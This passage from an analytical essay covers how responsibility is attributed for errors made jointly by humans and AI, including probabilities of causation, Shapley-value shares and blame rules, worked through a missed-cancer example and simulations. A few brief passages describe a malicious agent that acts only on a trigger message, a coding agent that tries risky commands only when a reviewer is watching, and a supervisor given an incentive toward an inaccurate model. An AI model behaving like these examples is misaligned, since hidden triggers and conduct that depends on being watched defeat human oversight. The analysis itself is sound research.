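But the 20 could be entirely different patients. Perhaps this radiologist distrusts the software and sometimes dismisses a tumour because the AI has marked it. If all 20 come from the 40 patients whose cancers the radiologist catches after a wrong mark, then a correct mark would have led the radiologist to catch the cancer in all 60 of the others, and the probability is 1. Both accounts match the table. A larger study could not distinguish them, because it would only measure the 60% and the 20% more precisely. To learn how far the two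 groups overlap, someone would have to observe the outcome of the same reading of the same patient under both marks.

Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, worked out what such data can establish. Their *probability of necessity* is the probability that the outcome would not have occurred without the factor, given that both did occur. For the AI's mark, its limits are:

- Lower limit: P(miss after wrong mark) minus P(miss after correct mark), divided by P(miss after wrong mark), or 0 if that is negative.
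- Upper limit: P(catch after correct mark) divided by P(miss after wrong mark), or 1 if that is more than 1.

| Factor | Lower limit | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| AI's wrong mark | (0.60 − 0.20) / 0.60 ≈ 0.67 | 0.80 / 0.60, so 1 |
| Hurried reading | (0.60 − 0.30) / 0.60 = 0.50 | 0.70 / 0.60, so 1 |

So the wrong mark was necessary for this miss with a probability between 0.67 and 1, and the hurry with a probability between 0.50 and 1. Tian and Pearl proved that nobody can narrow these limits without further data or assumptions. The two probabilities add up to at least 1.17, so they can't be shares of one error. The sum exceeds 1 because some of these patients would have been safe after either correction and so count towards both probabilities.

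The lower limit depends only on the *relative risk*, which is how many times as likely a miss is with the fault as without it. The limit equals 1 − 1/(relative risk). Tian and Pearl note that courts have often required a relative risk above 2, which guarantees a probability of necessity above one half. The wrong mark has a relative risk of 3, so it meets that standard. The hurry has a relative risk of exactly 2 and does not, although its true probability of necessity could be anywhere from one half to 1.

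These limits also assume that there is no *confounding*, meaning that nothing else makes both the fault and the miss more likely. The invented figures rule it out by assumption because they are for "scans like this one", but real figures could easily be misleading. An AI system probably makes more mistakes on faint tumours, which radiologists also tend to miss, so the scans it marks correctly will be easier on average. If hurried radiologists miss 40% of cancers on scans as faint as this one even after a correct mark, the lower limit for the AI's mistake drops from 0.67 to 0.33. The bias may run the other way for hurry. If radiologists rush scans that look easy and slow down for difficult ones, careful readings will look less effective than they are.

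A randomised experiment removes the confounding, for example a test that gives old scans wrong or correct marks at random. Combining such an experiment with ordinary records can work even better. Tian and Pearl show this with an invented lawsuit over a drug. In the experiment, 16 of every 1,000 patients die with the drug and 14 of every 1,000 without it, which suggests that the drug is to blame for only an eighth of the deaths among its users. In ordinary life, where half the patients choose the drug, 2 of every 1,000 users and 28 of every 1,000 non-users die.

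Deaths among people who avoid the drug account for all 14 deaths per 1,000 expected in the population if no one took it. Everyone who chooses the drug would therefore have survived without it, so the probability of necessity for a user who died is exactly 1. Tian and Pearl admit that they contrived the numbers. But radiologists choose when to hurry much as these patients chose the drug, so records of when they hurry could help narrow the range of the probability of necessity for the hurried reading.

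Knowing how the factors influence one another can also narrow the range. *Bounding Probabilities of Causation with Partial Causal Diagrams* (2026) develops a way to use this knowledge even when it is incomplete.

### Assumptions that produce a single number

An investigator has to add an assumption to get one figure instead of a range. The most common is *monotonicity*, which here means that a correct mark never causes a miss that a wrong mark would have avoided. If this holds and there is no confounding, the probability of necessity equals its lower limit, which is 0.67 for the wrong mark and, with the matching assumption about pace, 0.50 for the hurry. The visibility model gave these figures because it has monotonicity built in.

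It may be quite safe to assume that a drug or a poison never helps anybody, but the same assumption is less safe for a person's response to advice. A radiologist who has seen too many false alarms may react against a correct alarm, and a slow second look may lead a reader to abandon a correct first impression. I expect such cases to be uncommon, but even a few would push the true figure above the lower limit. Data can sometimes contradict monotonicity, as Tian and Pearl show, but can't prove it.

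With more than two possible outcomes, monotonicity is not enough. A radiologist might report a scan as normal, ask for another scan, recommend a follow-up in six months or order a biopsy. Oberst and Sontag illustrate the difficulty with four outcomes, numbered here from 1 to 4:

| Outcome | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability under the actual action | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Probability under the alternative action | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 |

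Oberst and Sontag build two models that both reproduce these probabilities exactly. If outcome 2 occurred, one model implies that the alternative action would certainly have led to outcome 3, and the other implies that it would certainly have led to outcome 4. No data can rule out the answer "outcome 3", though it seems odd because the alternative action makes outcome 3 less likely and leaves outcome 2 as likely as before.

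They therefore propose a condition called *counterfactual stability*. It allows the counterfactual outcome to differ from the actual one only if the alternative action multiplies the different outcome's probability by a larger factor than the actual outcome's probability. This excludes outcome 3 but permits outcome 4.

Their *Gumbel-max model* satisfies the condition. Each possible outcome gets a score, which is the logarithm of its probability plus a random number drawn from the Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell-shaped curve. The outcome with the highest score happens. To compute a counterfactual, the analyst draws random numbers consistent with what actually happened, keeps them, swaps in the probabilities for the alternative action, and checks which outcome now scores highest. Repeating this many times gives a probability for each outcome. When there are only two outcomes, counterfactual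 stability implies monotonicity, so for the missed cancer the model again gives 0.67 and 0.50.

The result can also be wrong because the frequencies are wrong. Oberst and Sontag deliberately produced this failure in a simulation of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They simulated 1,000 patients under a good treatment policy, then trained a program on the patients' records with blood glucose and diabetes left out. According to the counterfactual calculation, about 10% of the patients died but would most likely have lived under the program's treatment. In one of these cases, the full record showed that the program would have stopped treatment while the patient's glucose was dangerously low. The program was actually worse than the policy it would have replaced. Oberst and Sontag therefore recommend using the method to pick out cases for a doctor to review, which is a more modest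 use than deciding who caused a death.

### A framework for errors by a human and an AI

Most of this work concerns causes in general. Qi, Schölkopf and Jin made an early attempt to apply it specifically to people working with AI, in the arrangement where the AI decides the cases it is confident about and flags the rest for a human. They compare each error with what would have happened if a human had decided alone. An error is *avoidable* if the human alone would have got the case right, and *inevitable* if the human alone would have got it wrong too. They then apply these rules:

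| Type of error | Who is responsible |
|---|---|
| Avoidable | The AI and whoever designed the flagging mechanism |
| Inevitable, AI flagged the case | The human who decided |
| Inevitable, AI did not flag the case | The AI and whoever designed the flagging mechanism |

The rules were tested on a public collection of 5,863 chest X-rays, some showing pneumonia and some normal. A simple neural network served as the AI, and a stronger network, ResNet-18, stood in for the doctor. The combined system had an F1 score of 0.831, compared with 0.896 for ResNet-18 alone. F1 is a measure of accuracy that accounts for both missed cases and false alarms, with a maximum of 1. The combined system made 73 avoidable errors and 85 inevitable ones, and the AI had flagged only 2 of the 85.

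Under these rules, the "human" was responsible for 2 of the 158 errors, and the AI and its designers for the other 156. The counterfactual comparison shows only that 73 of those 156 would not have happened without the AI. Qi, Schölkopf and Jin assign the remaining 83, the unflagged inevitable errors, to the AI by stipulation, because they hold that a responsible system ought to consider asking for help. A reader who rejects that principle would hold the AI side responsible for less than half of the errors.

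The experiment was possible because the doctor was a neural network, which the researchers could run on every image to see what the "human" would have decided alone. Nobody can do that with a radiologist who has already seen the AI's answer. But the network's answer to an image is the same whether or not another program has analyzed it first, so the AI could not mislead it. This design made every error on a flagged case inevitable. The experiment could not have produced a doctor who would have been right alone but went wrong by trusting the AI, which is what may have happened in the invented case.

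The framework is also hard to apply to that case. The radiologist looks at every scan, so in effect the AI flags them all. Under the rules, the radiologist is responsible if they would have missed the tumour without AI. Otherwise, the AI and its designers are responsible, however hurried the reading was. The table doesn't show which applies, because it compares a wrong mark with a correct one and has no row for a reading without any mark. Deciding would take separate evidence about how radiologists perform unaided.

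In a second trial, on grading school essays, the same authors replaced one of two human graders with the language model GPT-4 and measured how well the combined grades agreed with the official ones. Agreement was 0.478 on a scale where 1 is perfect, and they reported the shortfall, 0.522, as the system's degree of blameworthiness. But their definition compares an action with a stated alternative, and the natural alternative here is two human graders, who would not have agreed perfectly with the official grades either. Because the 0.522 is measured against perfect agreement, it includes some disagreement that would have existed without GPT-4.

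### When one contributor responds to the other

People and AI agents change what they do in response to each other, which is a problem even for the Halpern-Pearl definition. *Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic, 2022) discusses a known puzzle in which a bodyguard puts an antidote in someone's coffee. An assassin, who poisons the coffee only if the antidote is already there, then adds the poison, and the victim lives. If we hold the poison fixed and take away the antidote, the victim dies, so the definition counts the antidote as a cause of the victim's survival, even though the assassin would not have added the poison without the antidote.

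Something similar could happen with a coding agent that attempts risky commands only when a human reviewer is on duty. If the reviewer stops one, then under the definition the reviewer has prevented an accident, even though the agent would not have attempted the command without a reviewer there.

One remedy is to exclude contingencies that are too abnormal. Halpern (2014), in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, reviews a version of the definition that takes normality into account. Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic found cases that this does not fix, and proposed a definition that also considers what each agent had observed when it acted. They compared the definitions on simulated games of Goofspiel, a card game. The largest total change in the players' degrees of responsibility after correcting for the problem ranged from 50% to 112%, depending on the method used to assign them. Because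 the differences can be this large, investigators who report a degree of responsibility need to say which definition they used.

A contributor could also exploit the problem on purpose. Du and Chen describe a malicious agent that behaves well unless it receives a certain innocent message. When it does, it issues a harmful command and cites the message as its reason. The message is then a but-for cause of the harm, and an accurate replay will confirm this with a degree of 1. Du and Chen therefore count someone as culpable only if that person also breached a duty. *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) examines the more general question of how agents should choose their strategies if they know how responsibility will be allocated.

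An investigator may want to know how much of an AI's effect came through the human's response. Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues (2024) study this in *Agent-Specific Effects* with a simulated sepsis patient. An AI recommends a treatment at each step, and a clinician can accept or override it. When the patient dies, the *total counterfactual effect* of a different recommendation is how much it would have raised the probability of a good outcome. A large total effect may mean that the other treatment was better, or that it was so plainly bad that the clinician would have overridden it with a good one. In the second case, it would be odd to conclude that the AI should have recommended the bad treatment.

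The *agent-specific effect* isolates the part that travels through the clinician. Computing it involves three versions of events:

1. The AI makes the different recommendation, and the analyst notes what the clinician would do from then on.
2. Everything happens as it actually did.
3. The AI does what it actually did throughout, but the clinician acts as in version 1.

The effect is the difference in outcome between versions 3 and 2. A clinician who always accepts the AI's advice makes no independent choices to carry over, so versions 3 and 2 are the same and the effect is zero. In the missed-cancer case, the AI's mark does nothing unless the radiologist acts on it, so the entire effect depends on how the radiologist responds. The measure is most informative between these two cases, when the AI's decision takes effect unless a person intervenes.

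In the simulation, Triantafyllou and colleagues took failed treatments and identified alternative actions that would have raised the probability of success by at least 0.8, repeating this for clinicians with different levels of trust in the AI. At a trust level of 0.6, where 1 means never overriding the AI, close to 40% of the AI's alternative actions had an effect of more than 0.75 through the clinician. So even with a fairly trusting clinician, much of the apparent effect of the AI's choice often depended on how the clinician would have reacted. The average effect through the clinician shrank as trust increased and reached zero at full trust. An older measure, which follows causal paths instead of agents, sometimes found an effect through clinicians who never overrode the AI.

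The clinician was simulated by a trained program with an adjustable probability of overriding the AI. A real clinician's trust probably varies with the patient, the time of day and the AI's last mistake. The calculation also assumes *noise monotonicity*, which means that the possible values of each variable have an order, and a higher value of the hidden random factor never produces a result lower in that order. In a separate test where the researchers knew the right answers, assuming the wrong order could cause substantial errors. The sepsis results held up under five other randomly chosen sets of orders, but nobody knows the right order for a real patient.

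In *Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making*, the same group (Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues, 2024) later divided a total counterfactual effect into parts. In one simulation, a patient's treatment failed after the clinician followed the AI's advice at step 10 and used mechanical ventilation. They estimate that the treatment would have succeeded with a probability of 82% if the clinician had overridden the AI and given vasopressors, which raise blood pressure. They attribute 54.4% of this effect to the change in the patient's condition and 45.6% to what the clinician and the AI would have done differently afterwards.

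## Dividing the error into shares

A hospital and a software vendor that have to split the cost of the missed cancer need shares that add up to the whole. The probabilities of necessity are little help because they add up to more than 1, with at least 0.67 for the AI's wrong mark and at least 0.50 for the hurried reading. The usual method is the *Shapley value*, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 as a way to divide what a group of players gains by cooperating. For an error, it divides the risk that better conduct would have removed.

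### Calculating the shares

Imagine correcting the faults one at a time until none is left, and crediting each contributor with the fall in risk when their turn comes. A contributor's Shapley value is the average of this fall over every possible order of correction. The invented case has only two orders:

| Order of correction | Risk removed by correcting the AI | Risk removed by correcting the radiologist |
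|---|---|---|
| AI first | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| Radiologist first | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| Average | 0.30 | 0.20 |

Correcting the mark first lowers the probability of a miss from 0.60 to 0.20, and a careful reading then lowers it to 0.10. If the careful reading comes first, it lowers the probability to 0.30, and correcting the mark then lowers it to 0.10. Averaging each contributor's reductions over the two orders gives the AI a share of 0.30 and the radiologist 0.20, or 60% and 40%. These shares add up to 0.50, the total reduction from both corrections, whereas the reductions from each correction alone, 0.40 and 0.30, add up to 0.70. Neither contributor is assigned the remaining 0.10, which is the probability of a miss even with a correct mark and a careful reading.

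For any number of contributors, let v(S) be the risk removed by correcting the contributors in group S and leaving everyone else as they were. With n contributors, the share of contributor i is:

share of i = sum over all groups S without i of ( |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ) × ( v(S and i) − v(S) )

|S| is the number of contributors in S, and the fraction is the proportion of orders in which exactly the members of S come before i. The number of groups doubles with each extra contributor, so an investigator of an error with ten contributors needs to estimate the risk for 1,024 combinations of behaviour.

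These shares describe the risk for scans like this one. The visibility model from the last section, in which the same tumours are always the hard ones, also gives 60% and 40% for this patient. Without that model, the table of frequencies is consistent with an AI share anywhere from 30% to 80% for this patient. The share is highest if a correct mark would certainly have saved the patient, and lowest if a careful reading certainly would have.

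### Why this formula

Many other formulas would also divide 0.50 between two parties. Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, list three properties that together leave only the Shapley value among rules that divide the whole amount:

- *Symmetry*: two contributors whose corrections always remove the same risk get the same share.
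- *Dummy*: a contributor whose correction never removes any risk gets nothing.
- *Additivity*: if there are two separate harms, the shares of each add up to the shares of the combined harm.

Symmetry and the dummy property are hard to dispute. Additivity is more doubtful, and Kumar and colleagues quote a game theory textbook that calls it "mathematically convenient". Without it, an investigator could divide the total equally among everyone who made any difference, which would give the AI and the radiologist 0.25 each.

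In 1985 the economist Peyton Young derived the same formula without assuming additivity. He required instead that a contributor's share depend only on how much risk their own correction removes at each point, and never fall when those amounts rise. This seems a more natural requirement for a fair rule. It also excludes equal division, under which the radiologist's share would grow if the AI's mistake became more harmful. *On Blame Attribution for Accountable Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic, 2021) shows that Young's result also holds for blame.

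### How the baseline changes the shares

So far, correcting the radiologist has meant replacing a hurried reading with a careful one. Suppose the baseline is instead a typical radiologist, who misses 50% of such cancers after a wrong mark and 16% after a correct one. Correcting the AI first now lowers the chance of a miss by 0.40, and then correcting the radiologist lowers it by only 0.04. In the other order, correcting the radiologist lowers it by 0.10 and correcting the AI lowers it by 0.34. Averaging the two orders gives the AI a share of 0.37 and the radiologist a share of 0.07. The radiologist's portion falls from 40% to 16%, though no fact about the event has changed.

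The AI's baseline matters too. A correct mark is what a perfect system would have produced, but a typical system might mark only 80% of such scans correctly. Combining the two choices gives four answers:

| Baseline for the AI | Baseline for the radiologist | AI's share | Radiologist's share | Radiologist's portion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct mark | Careful | 0.30 | 0.20 | 40% |
| Correct mark | Typical | 0.37 | 0.07 | 16% |
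| Typical system | Careful | 0.24 | 0.22 | 48% |
| Typical system | Typical | 0.30 | 0.08 | 20% |

The second row compares the AI with perfection and the radiologist with colleagues. An analyst could easily do this without noticing, because a wrong mark is obviously wrong, while a reading is only hurried compared with another reading. With a typical baseline, a bad habit also doesn't count as a fault if it is common enough. If the whole department hurries, no radiologist is assigned a share of the error for hurrying.

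Comparing everyone with the best possible conduct has its own problem, which Triantafyllou and colleagues illustrate with a collision at a junction. One driver runs a stop sign but could have done nothing to avoid the crash. The other is driving under the speed limit and would probably have avoided the crash by speeding. Under a rule based only on outcomes, the second driver gets more of the blame, although only the first broke the law.

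The shares also depend on how many contributors the investigator counts. Kumar and colleagues show this for the inputs to a machine-learning model, where adding a duplicate of one input changes the scores of all the others. Similarly, dividing "the AI" into the vendor that trained it and the hospital department that configured it changes the radiologist's share, even though the radiologist did the same thing. If either the vendor or the department could have produced a correct mark by acting differently, the radiologist's share falls from 40% to 33%, because somebody else has already fixed the mark in more of the orders. If both would have had to act differently, the radiologist's share rises to 47%.

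### The same shares can call for different repairs

Suppose that correcting either fault would certainly have prevented the miss. Whichever correction comes first gets all the credit, so each contributor gets half on average. Now suppose that only both corrections together would have prevented it. The second correction gets all the credit, so each contributor again gets half on average. Kumar and colleagues note that, in general, if nothing happens until every player takes part, all the players get equal amounts.

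But the hospital should do different things in the two cases. In the first, it can choose the cheaper repair, and adding the other would not have helped this patient. In the second, paying for only one repair would have wasted the money. Chockler and Halpern's degree of responsibility distinguishes the two cases, but the Shapley value does not, because it averages over the orders. Kumar and colleagues similarly complain that the effect of actually changing one thing is just one of the numbers in the average.

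Both kinds of case are present in the invented example. In 100 patients with scans like this one, the hurried radiologist misses 60 cancers after wrong marks. On the visibility model, nothing either party could correct would have helped 10 of them. The Shapley value divides the other 50 like this:

| Patients | What would have prevented the miss | AI's part | Radiologist's part |
|---|---|---|---|
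| 10 | A correct mark, but not a careful reading | 10 | 0 |
| 30 | Either correction | 15 | 15 |
| 10 | Only both corrections together | 5 | 5 |
| 50 | | 30 | 20 |

The two shares differ only because of the ten patients in the first row. The formula splits the other 40, four fifths of the total, evenly between the AI and the human, whether one correction would have been enough or both were needed. "60% AI, 40% human" is therefore less a measurement of the AI's greater influence than it sounds. Reporting the three savings, 0.40, 0.30 and 0.50, would be more useful, because readers can calculate the shares from them but can't tell from the shares alone which repair to make.

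### Rules that blame too much or too little

Triantafyllou and colleagues compare the Shapley value with four other rules. They study agents that work towards a common goal over many steps. The amount to divide is the gap between the agents' expected score and the best score they could have achieved.

*Marginal contribution* blames each agent for what it could have saved by itself, with everyone else unchanged. The *Banzhaf index* uses the same differences as the Shapley value but gives every group equal weight. *Max-efficient rationality* assigns as much blame as it can without giving any group more than that group could have saved by itself. *Average participation*, their own proposal, takes each possible group, splits what it could have saved equally among the members who make any difference, and averages over the groups. For the missed cancer, the rules give:

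| Rule | AI | Radiologist | Total, out of 0.50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| Banzhaf index | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| Marginal contribution | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| Max-efficient rationality | 0.20 to 0.40 | 0.10 to 0.30 | 0.50 |
| Average participation | 0.22 | 0.18 | 0.40 |

Marginal contribution over-blames here, since it assigns 0.70 when better conduct could have saved only 0.50. When the two corrections would help only if made together, it assigns no blame. The Banzhaf index agrees with the Shapley value for two contributors, but it can over-blame larger groups. If three people each made a mistake and correcting any two would have prevented the accident, each person gets 1/2, so the shares total 1.5 instead of 1. Average participation never over-blames, but it leaves some of the error unassigned, a fifth of it in the case of the missed cancer.

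The Shapley value has a different flaw, which is that it can blame an agent more for performing better. The 2021 paper proves this with a very small game. Two agents each choose action 0, 1 or 2:

- If both choose 0, they score 0.
- If either chooses 2 and the other chooses 0 or 2, they score 2, the maximum.
- Any other pair of choices scores 0.9.

At first both agents choose 0. The shortfall is 2, and either could have removed it by choosing 2, so each gets a blame of 1. Then the first agent improves slightly and chooses 1. The score rises to 0.9 and the shortfall falls to 1.1. But now nothing the second agent does can raise the score, so its blame drops to 0 and the first agent's rises from 1 to 1.1.

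This is a reasonable description of who could have fixed the outcome but a bad incentive, because the first agent would have been better off not improving. Triantafyllou and colleagues also prove that any rule, not only the Shapley value, will sometimes blame an agent more for improving if the rule assigns the whole shortfall, treats equal contributors equally and never blames someone who could not have made a difference. In this game, those three requirements alone force the first agent's blame to rise from 1 to 1.1 when it improves. Average participation drops the first requirement, and the agent's blame falls from 1 to 0.73 instead. But it guarantees that better performance never brings more blame only if the improvement doesn't change which agents could make a difference.

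They tested the rules in two simulations. In one, two agents jointly move a single character across a grid with dangerous squares. The first agent picks the moves, sometimes misjudging how dangerous a square is, and the second can override it for a small penalty, much like a person supervising an AI system. The supervisor plans its overrides using a model of the first agent, and it performed best when that model was accurate. Marginal contribution and average participation also assigned it the least blame in that case, but the Shapley value and the Banzhaf index assigned it the least blame when its model was wrong. A supervisor whose pay depended on its Shapley share would therefore have an incentive to keep an inaccurate model of the system it supervised.

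The other simulation had four agents who all kept making the wrong choice, and it varied how many would have had to choose differently to change the outcome. Only the Shapley value assigned exactly the full amount of blame each time. Marginal contribution assigned too much when one agent was enough, and neither it nor max-efficient rationality assigned any when two or more were needed. The Banzhaf index assigned too much when exactly two were needed, and average participation assigned less as the number rose. The paper's conclusion that no single rule is best seems right. An organisation that wants each party to improve might prefer average participation, but that rule would be a poor choice for dividing a compensation bill, because somebody has to pay the part it leaves out.

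### When the investigator is unsure what happened

All of these rules assume that the investigator knows what each contributor did. For cases where this is uncertain, Triantafyllou and colleagues propose a principle called *Blackstone consistency*, after William Blackstone, the English jurist who thought it better to let ten guilty people escape than to make one innocent person suffer. It requires that no contributor get more blame than they would if the facts were known. An investigator can satisfy it by calculating each contributor's share under every possibility that fits the evidence and assigning each contributor their own lowest share.

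Suppose the hospital has lost all evidence of the radiologist's pace. If the reading was hurried, the shares are 0.30 for the AI and 0.20 for the radiologist. If it was careful, the risk was only 0.30 to begin with, and the shares are 0.20 and 0. Blackstone consistency therefore gives the AI 0.20 and the radiologist nothing. Averaging the radiologist's two possible shares would give 0.10, which would be unfair if the radiologist had been careful.

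In the simulations, calculating Shapley values from a single best estimate of the agents' behaviour usually over-blamed someone, and did so more as the uncertainty grew. The Blackstone-consistent version never over-blamed anyone, but it assigned less total blame as the uncertainty grew. The blame assigned by marginal contribution and max-efficient rationality dropped to zero even when the uncertainty was small. The blame assigned by average participation stayed closest to what it would have been with full information.

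One drawback of this protection is that contributors who receive too little blame have less reason to improve. The principle also gives the hospital a reason not to record viewing times if it controls the logs and would have to pay the radiologist's share. An investigator who adopts the principle probably needs an exception for anyone who failed to keep records they should have kept.

### Applications to crashes and medical treatment

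Niu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Who is Responsible?*, use the Shapley value to divide responsibility for road accidents. Their measure, the "degree of responsibility", differs from Chockler and Halpern's measure of the same name and always adds up to 1. For each moment before a crash, they let some of the vehicles switch to the safest available action while the others do what they did, and assume that everyone acts as safely as possible from then on. They calculate the probability of a crash for each group of vehicles, add these up over all the moments, and divide the result with the Shapley formula.

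They reconstructed three crashes from the files of the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration in a driving simulator:

| Crash | Responsibility |
|---|---|
| A car hits a stationary pedestrian while another car drives alongside | Car that hit the pedestrian 1, other car 0 |
| A car making a U-turn collides with a motorcycle, with a third vehicle nearby | Car 0.5, motorcycle 0.5, third vehicle 0 |
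| An SUV leaving a petrol station merges into a truck's path | SUV 1, truck 0 |

In the second crash, either the car or the motorcycle could have avoided the collision by stopping, so the formula gave them equal shares, as it always does when either of two corrections would have been enough. It ignores who had the right of way, and Niu and colleagues acknowledge that they leave out law and convention. The truck's share was zero partly because the model gave it no alternative to continuing in its lane, though a real driver might have been able to brake. The same could happen to the human or the AI in a joint error. If an investigator's model of the missed cancer doesn't let the radiologist ask a colleague for a second opinion, failing to ask can't add to the radiologist's share.

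The Shapley value can also divide the effect of a single decision. In the simulated sepsis case described earlier, 45.6% of the effect of overriding the AI came through what the clinician and the AI would have done afterwards. To divide this part between the two, Triantafyllou and colleagues calculate how much of it remains if only the clinician responds to the change, if only the AI does, and if both do. They then apply the Shapley formula to those figures.

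Triantafyllou and colleagues suggest that a clinician might reasonably be expected to foresee how the patient would respond, but not how an unfamiliar AI system would. On that view, the clinician should bear 73.5% of the blame for the decision. The other 26.5% is for consequences that came through the AI's later recommendations. This use of shares is appealing because it excuses people only from consequences they could not have predicted. But the AI should not necessarily bear the 26.5%, since its later recommendations may have been good.

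They also checked whether they needed the Shapley formula or could have measured the effect through each party separately and added the two. Across 8,728 alternative actions in 600 failed treatments, the separate effects did not add up to the joint effect, with discrepancies of up to 95%. So the interaction between a clinician and an AI system can be very large, at least in this simulator, and adding the separate effects can give a badly wrong total.

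In another experiment, a language model gave instructions to two agents that were delivering objects on a grid. The researchers forced one agent to pick up a green object instead of the pink one it had been told to collect, and the language model responded with a new destination. The method attributed none of the resulting effect on the score to the language model, because the model could not move anything on the grid itself. It attributed all of the agents' part of the effect to the agent that carried the object. An AI that only gives advice could likewise get a share of zero, even if a person followed its advice exactly.

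### Whether there is anything to measure

A more basic objection is that no share can be correct, because there is no fact about how much each contributor caused. The geneticist Richard Lewontin made this argument about genes and environment in a 1974 article, *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes* (reprinted as Lewontin, 2006). When two bricklayers build a wall together, he says, counting each man's bricks shows how much he contributed. But when one man only prepares the mortar that the other uses, comparing the amount of mortar with the amount of brick can't show who built more of the wall. He concludes that when causes interact, it is "conceptually impossible" to assign quantities to the causes of an individual event.

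The philosopher Elliott Sober developed the point in *Apportioning causal responsibility* (1988; reprint dated 2010). He starts with an answerable question, whether a particle's acceleration is due more to gravity or to electricity. Newton's law gives the force due to mass and Coulomb's law gives the force due to charge, so a physicist can calculate each separately and compare them. No similar law gives the amount of missed cancer that a wrong mark produces by itself, because how much a wrong mark matters depends on who is reading the scan.

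Scientists often respond by asking instead how much of the *variation* in height across a population is due to genes. They can estimate this even if nobody can say how many inches of one man's height came from his genes. Lewontin objects that this answers a different question, and that the answer depends on the population. The invented figures show the same dependence. In a department where 80% of readings are hurried, a wrong mark raises the probability of a miss by an average of 0.36. Where only 20% are hurried, the average increase is 0.24. The AI is equally bad in both departments, and neither number measures what it contributed to one patient's missed cancer.

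According to Northcott (2006), in *Causal efficacy and the analysis of variance*, it is widely accepted that neither genes nor environment deserves particular credit in a single case, although one may account for more of the variation in a population. However, *Brute Luck and Responsibility* (2010) bases an account of partial moral responsibility on partial causal contribution, and Strassfeld, in *Causal Comparisons*, examines whether courts could use any of several meanings of "a more important cause" to apportion liability. Such proposals need a way to compare causes that interact, and the brick and mortar example shows how hard it is to find one.

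The objection applies only to the part of the error where the two contributions interact, which in the invented case is 40 of the 50 preventable misses. If each correction removed the same amount of risk whatever the other party did, the order of the corrections wouldn't matter and shares would be uncontroversial. The objection also doesn't affect but-for claims, because it can still be true that a correct mark would have saved this patient. Nor does it apply to questions about which of two alternative causes was at work, such as whether a Waymo car passed a bus because of the old software flaw or because of a remote assistant's wrong answer. Lewontin thinks such questions are well worth asking.

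A defender of shares can accept all this and reply that a share is a fair way to divide the error, not a measurement of what each contributor caused. When three people share a taxi, there is no fact about how much of the fare each one caused, but some ways of splitting it are fairer than others. The rules in the 2021 paper come largely from work on this kind of cost sharing, and the properties behind them, such as equal treatment and charging nothing to people who make no difference, are requirements of fairness. This is a good reply, and probably the only one that works for a single event. It also explains why the Shapley value could be acceptable for dividing a bill but misleading as an explanation. Critics have called it misleading for explaining AI models, and *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that it can rank irrelevant inputs above relevant ones.

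But the reply limits what an investigator may claim. No evidence could support the finding that "the AI caused 60% of the error." An investigator could support the narrower claim that "under the Shapley rule, compared with a correct mark and a careful reading, the AI's side bears 60%," but the parties may then ask why they should accept that rule and those baselines. The taxi passengers can settle such questions before they get in, and a hospital and a vendor could do the same by writing the rule and the baselines into their contract. If the hospital and vendor wait until after a missed cancer, each will favor the baseline that it knows will lower its bill.

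## Finding out what the human could have known and done

The shares in the last section came from comparing the radiologist with someone who reads the scan carefully. That comparison is fair only if this radiologist had the chance to read carefully and would have seen something by doing so. To distinguish a careless reader from one who had no realistic chance, an investigator needs to ask whether the error was visible, whether there was time to find it, whether the person had the authority to act on it, and whether a comparable person would have caught it. The software vendor may point out that the scan was on the screen and the radiologist could have overridden the mark, but something similar is true of almost any error in which a person made the final decision.

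### Visibility, time and authority

The radiologist had the scan, which is evidence independent of the AI's mark, while an engineer who reads only an agent's written diagnosis has no independent evidence. *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (Douer and Meyer, 2018) raises the extreme case, in which everything a person knows about an event comes from the system they are working with. In many real cases, which fall in between, the person could have confirmed the error but only with a lot of work. People defer to AI more when its output is harder to check, according to the review *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*.

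Whether the human had time to catch the error depends on their whole workload. Suppose the radiologist had an hour to read 100 scans, or 36 seconds for each, and a careful reading takes a minute. The radiologist could have read this scan or any other carefully, but not all 100. Spending longer on this patient would have left even less time for others, and nobody knew in advance which patient needed it. If the department set the list, it at least partly caused the hurry. The AI can also add to reading time. In a mammography study by Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026), *Automation bias in action*, ten British readers took a median of 25 seconds per reading when the AI showed no prompts and 34 seconds when it showed four or more, according to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*.

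A person who notices a problem in time still needs the authority to act. Douer and Meyer describe a "responsibility-authority double bind", in which an organisation gives someone a role without the power to carry it out. A hospital would create one if it held radiologists responsible for every verdict but required a supervisor's signature before they could depart from the AI's mark.

A person with full authority to override an AI may still not know when to use it. *AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026) describes quiz tournaments in which expert players could mute an AI teammate that kept answering wrongly. Eight of the nine teams scored more by muting than they would have by leaving their AI teammates on. Yet only 9% of their muting decisions came at the moment a player with perfect knowledge of the coming questions would have chosen, and 73% came too late. An investigator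 who asks why a supervisor didn't step in sooner can easily hold the supervisor to the same impossible standard.

### The substitution test

The *substitution test* is to imagine a comparable person in the same position and judge whether they would have acted differently. The psychologist James Reason popularised it in *Managing the Risks of Organizational Accidents* (1997). If the substitute would probably have done the same thing, blaming the individual makes little sense, because the next person in the job would be just as likely to make the mistake.

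The hospital could show the scan to ten radiologists with similar training, at the same pace and with the same AI mark on the screen, and count how many catch the cancer. This is better than imagining what they would do, but the result can be misleading if the panel is small. Even if 30% of radiologists would catch this cancer, there is a 17% chance that nobody on a panel of five would.

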